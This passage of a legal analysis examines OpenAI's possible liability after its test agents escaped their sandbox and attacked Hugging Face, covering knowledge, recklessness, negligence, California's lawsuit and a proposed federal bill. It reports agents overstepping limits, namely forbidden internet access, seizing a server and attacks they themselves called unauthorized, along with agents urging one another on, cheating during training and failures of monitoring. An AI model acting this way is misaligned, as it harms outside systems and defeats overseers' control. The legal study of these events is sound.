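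Some of the agents noted in their reasoning that they lacked permission. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on because it might lead to a solution. Another paused over doing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If the agents had been human employees, a court would have good evidence that they knew they had no permission.

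OpenAI would share that knowledge if a court treated the agents as part of its corporate mind. Under a narrower rule, the company would be treated as knowing only what was in logs that it had a reason to search and could search easily. OpenAI had a reason by 5 July, when it discovered that agents had taken over an internal server, and its later review showed that it could search their reasoning on a large scale. This is the best argument that OpenAI had that knowledge at the time of the attack. But the rule would be new law, and a criminal court would more likely treat an unread log as evidence of carelessness.

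Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this. Repeated incidents do make ignorance of the danger implausible, but they don't make the next break-in practically certain.

California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Whether that amounts to practical certainty depends on the number of runs. If the 80 incidents came from a million runs, the rate was 1 in 12,500, which raises the same difficulty as company A's four break-ins a year.

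### Recklessness and the warnings before the attack

The evidence for recklessness is much stronger, because several people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble before 11 July. Most of the events in this table come from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date | What happened at OpenAI | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Awareness that the isolation could fail |
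| 27 June | On-call staff traced suspicious network activity to the hacking test and advised that it needn't stop | Awareness, and perhaps a decision to run the risk |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal server | Awareness that agents would break into systems they were only meant to use |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed after repairs | Disregard, if the repairs were plainly inadequate |
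| 11–13 July | Monitoring didn't lead OpenAI to the intrusion while it was happening | Careless monitoring |

Under the approach in *Johnson v. State*, nobody at OpenAI had to foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular. A responder who knew on 5 July that agents had seized a server and that it could reach the internet had good reason to see that the agents might attack someone outside the company.

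OpenAI answers that nobody put the facts together. It acknowledges that a team saw forbidden internet access in May, but maintains that the leaders of the July response didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. The same thing happened at the Bank of New England, where employees each knew part of what the bank needed to know. But the on-call staff had already identified the message board on 27 June, which weakens OpenAI's answer. If they didn't tell the people who ran the response a week later, that was a serious failure of communication, though it may not have been anyone's conscious choice.

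OpenAI's next steps also count in its favour. On 5 and 6 July it took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. The agents then got out through flaws nobody had known about. A company that repairs a fault but misses another route has usually been careless at most. A jury could still find recklessness if engineers had warned that the repairs wouldn't hold, or if managers had restarted the tests after two days to meet a deadline.

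Even then, it isn't clear what crime OpenAI would have committed, since recklessness about the access doesn't satisfy either hacking statute. The finding would matter more for punitive damages. California allows them for conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety, but a company owes them only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault or approved the conduct. Whether OpenAI had to pay them could therefore depend on what its leaders understood in early July.

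### Negligence and the missing monitor

A negligence claim wouldn't depend on whether the leaders understood the warnings. Legal experts interviewed for the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected civil suits over rogue agents to rest mainly on negligence.

OpenAI's experiments after the attack are the best evidence of the precautions it could have taken. In one experiment, it gave the models the instructions and software that customers' versions have, and their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also tried an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky commands before an agent runs them. In preliminary trials, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined.

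OpenAI had to leave some safeguards off to measure what the models could do, since a filter that blocks hacking would also block a test of hacking. But a reviewer that stopped only commands aimed outside the sandbox would have left the measurement largely intact, and OpenAI already offered such a reviewer to customers. It would have used computing power and caused false alarms, but the models were learning to attack computers and had already broken out once. Leaving the reviewer out looks careless by the Hand formula, even if the probability and size of the loss were only roughly known.

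The 80 or more losses of control bear on negligence differently depending on when each happened and when OpenAI learned of it. Any that staff knew of before July would show that OpenAI had warning, while those it found only by searching old records would show that its monitoring had missed them. Incidents after July would be little evidence of how careful OpenAI was before the attack, but they would support an order to change its testing now.

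A private claimant could still lose because of the type of damage. Hugging Face's losses are probably mostly the costs of investigation, repairs and lost working time, and California limits negligence claims for purely financial loss. In 2019 its Supreme Court denied compensation to businesses near Los Angeles that lost income because of a huge gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage.

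### OpenAI's account of itself

OpenAI says its models' actions were "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. It runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and a test with every safeguard in place would understate the danger. That is a proper reason to take a risk. If OpenAI had skipped the test and released the model, a customer might have discovered the same behaviour with far less control over it.

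OpenAI also attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The prototype was meant only for internal research, and the attack didn't affect OpenAI's customers' data. After OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents, it told Hugging Face, shut the test down and, on 25 July, stopped all work on the prototype. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the models' behaviour. It has called the incident a "warning shot" and concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

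The rarity of the combination is a weak defence to negligence, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. OpenAI's openness deserves more weight. Nearly everything in the table of warnings comes from a report it published itself, and a court that punished it for those admissions would encourage other companies to publish less. But California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

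### Why California pleaded nuisance and unfair competition

California is suing OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The suit avoids most of the difficulties with hacking statutes by relying on two older kinds of claim that don't require anyone at OpenAI to have intended a break-in. It also doesn't depend on Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

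A *public nuisance* is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the comfort, safety or property of a considerable number of people. Traditional examples are blocked roads and foul smoke. Careless conduct can be enough for liability. The state can ask a judge to order the defendant to remove the nuisance (abatement). In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court made three companies pay towards removing lead paint from old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was poisonous.

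The July attack harmed one company and some of its users, which makes the nuisance claim harder to establish. California therefore presents OpenAI's testing as a continuing threat to every computer connected to the internet, and cites later attacks on code databases, public information websites and a foreign government's health records. This argument is stronger the more of the 80 incidents reached outsiders. But a risk of future break-ins is quite different from a factory's smoke, and courts have sometimes refused to extend nuisance law to new problems. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid manufacturer.

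The claim for unfair competition looks stronger. California's statute forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it was breaking its own policies and missing signs of escape. A judge could decide the claim by comparing OpenAI's statements with its practice, without deciding what an AI agent intends or whose mind it extends.

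The state is seeking abatement, an injunction and civil penalties. An injunction could, for example, require better isolation or outside monitoring before OpenAI resumed a type of test. The penalties are up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If each of the 17,000 actions against Hugging Face counted, it would be $42.5 million. Counting misleading statements could raise the total further. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under this statute and a related one, for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh.

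None of this money would go to Hugging Face as damages. AB 316 would bar OpenAI from defending a damages claim in California by arguing that its agents had acted autonomously.

### If another company had run the test

If company A had instead trained the prototype and company B, a testing firm, had run it in its own sandbox, each company would have had only part of the evidence. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased during the prototype's training, which sometimes rewarded them. A would have had the records of that training, and B would have seen the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

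In that case, perhaps neither company knew enough to be reckless. Courts that add up what employees know do so only within one company. B could say that it did not know how the model had learned to behave, and A could say that nobody had told it about the server. Both could be liable in negligence, A for failing to test for the behaviour or warn of it, and B for restarting the test. The maker of the server's software and the users who exposed their credentials might also share responsibility.

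A hacking claim would also raise the question of who accessed the computer. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) concludes from *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a recent dispute over an AI agent, that liability under the federal statute may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the server. That test would point to B if B ran the agent on its own machines, but it might point to A if A hosted the model and the agent's traffic came from A, even though B had set the task. Dividing blame this way would be arbitrary, since a company could change its liability by rerouting its traffic without making anyone safer.

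### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Josh Hawley chaired the Senate hearing at which Ohm spoke and used it to promote a bill on agents that hack, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced it. Like Hawley's other AI bills, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

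The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create criminal and civil liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes different tests for developers and operators. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking. Operators, who roughly correspond to deployers, would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could all prosecute. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

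Under the test for developers, prosecutors would not have to prove intentional access. OpenAI plainly knew that its prototype could hack, because it was measuring how well the prototype did so. The developer of almost any capable coding agent also knows that its agent can hack, so the case would depend entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That is a sensible question for a civil court, but it is a severe test for sending someone to prison, because an ordinary lapse would be enough to convict.

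The test for operators is harder to interpret. If "recklessly" describes the agent, a court would have to decide whether a machine can be reckless before it could convict a person. If it describes the operator, the test is much more familiar but hard to reconcile with the requirement of knowledge. On either reading, an operator who carelessly gave an agent unrestricted internet access and never thought about the danger would escape conviction, while the developer could be convicted for a comparable oversight.

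In the invented case, the bill would put company A at risk if it left out the second model that checks commands, and would mostly spare firm B. OpenAI would have to meet both tests, because it both built and ran the agents. Bailey doubts that amending the statute would help much, partly because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Congress could answer that objection by punishing anyone who recklessly *causes* unauthorised access, whether through an AI agent, a self-copying program like Morris's or anything else.
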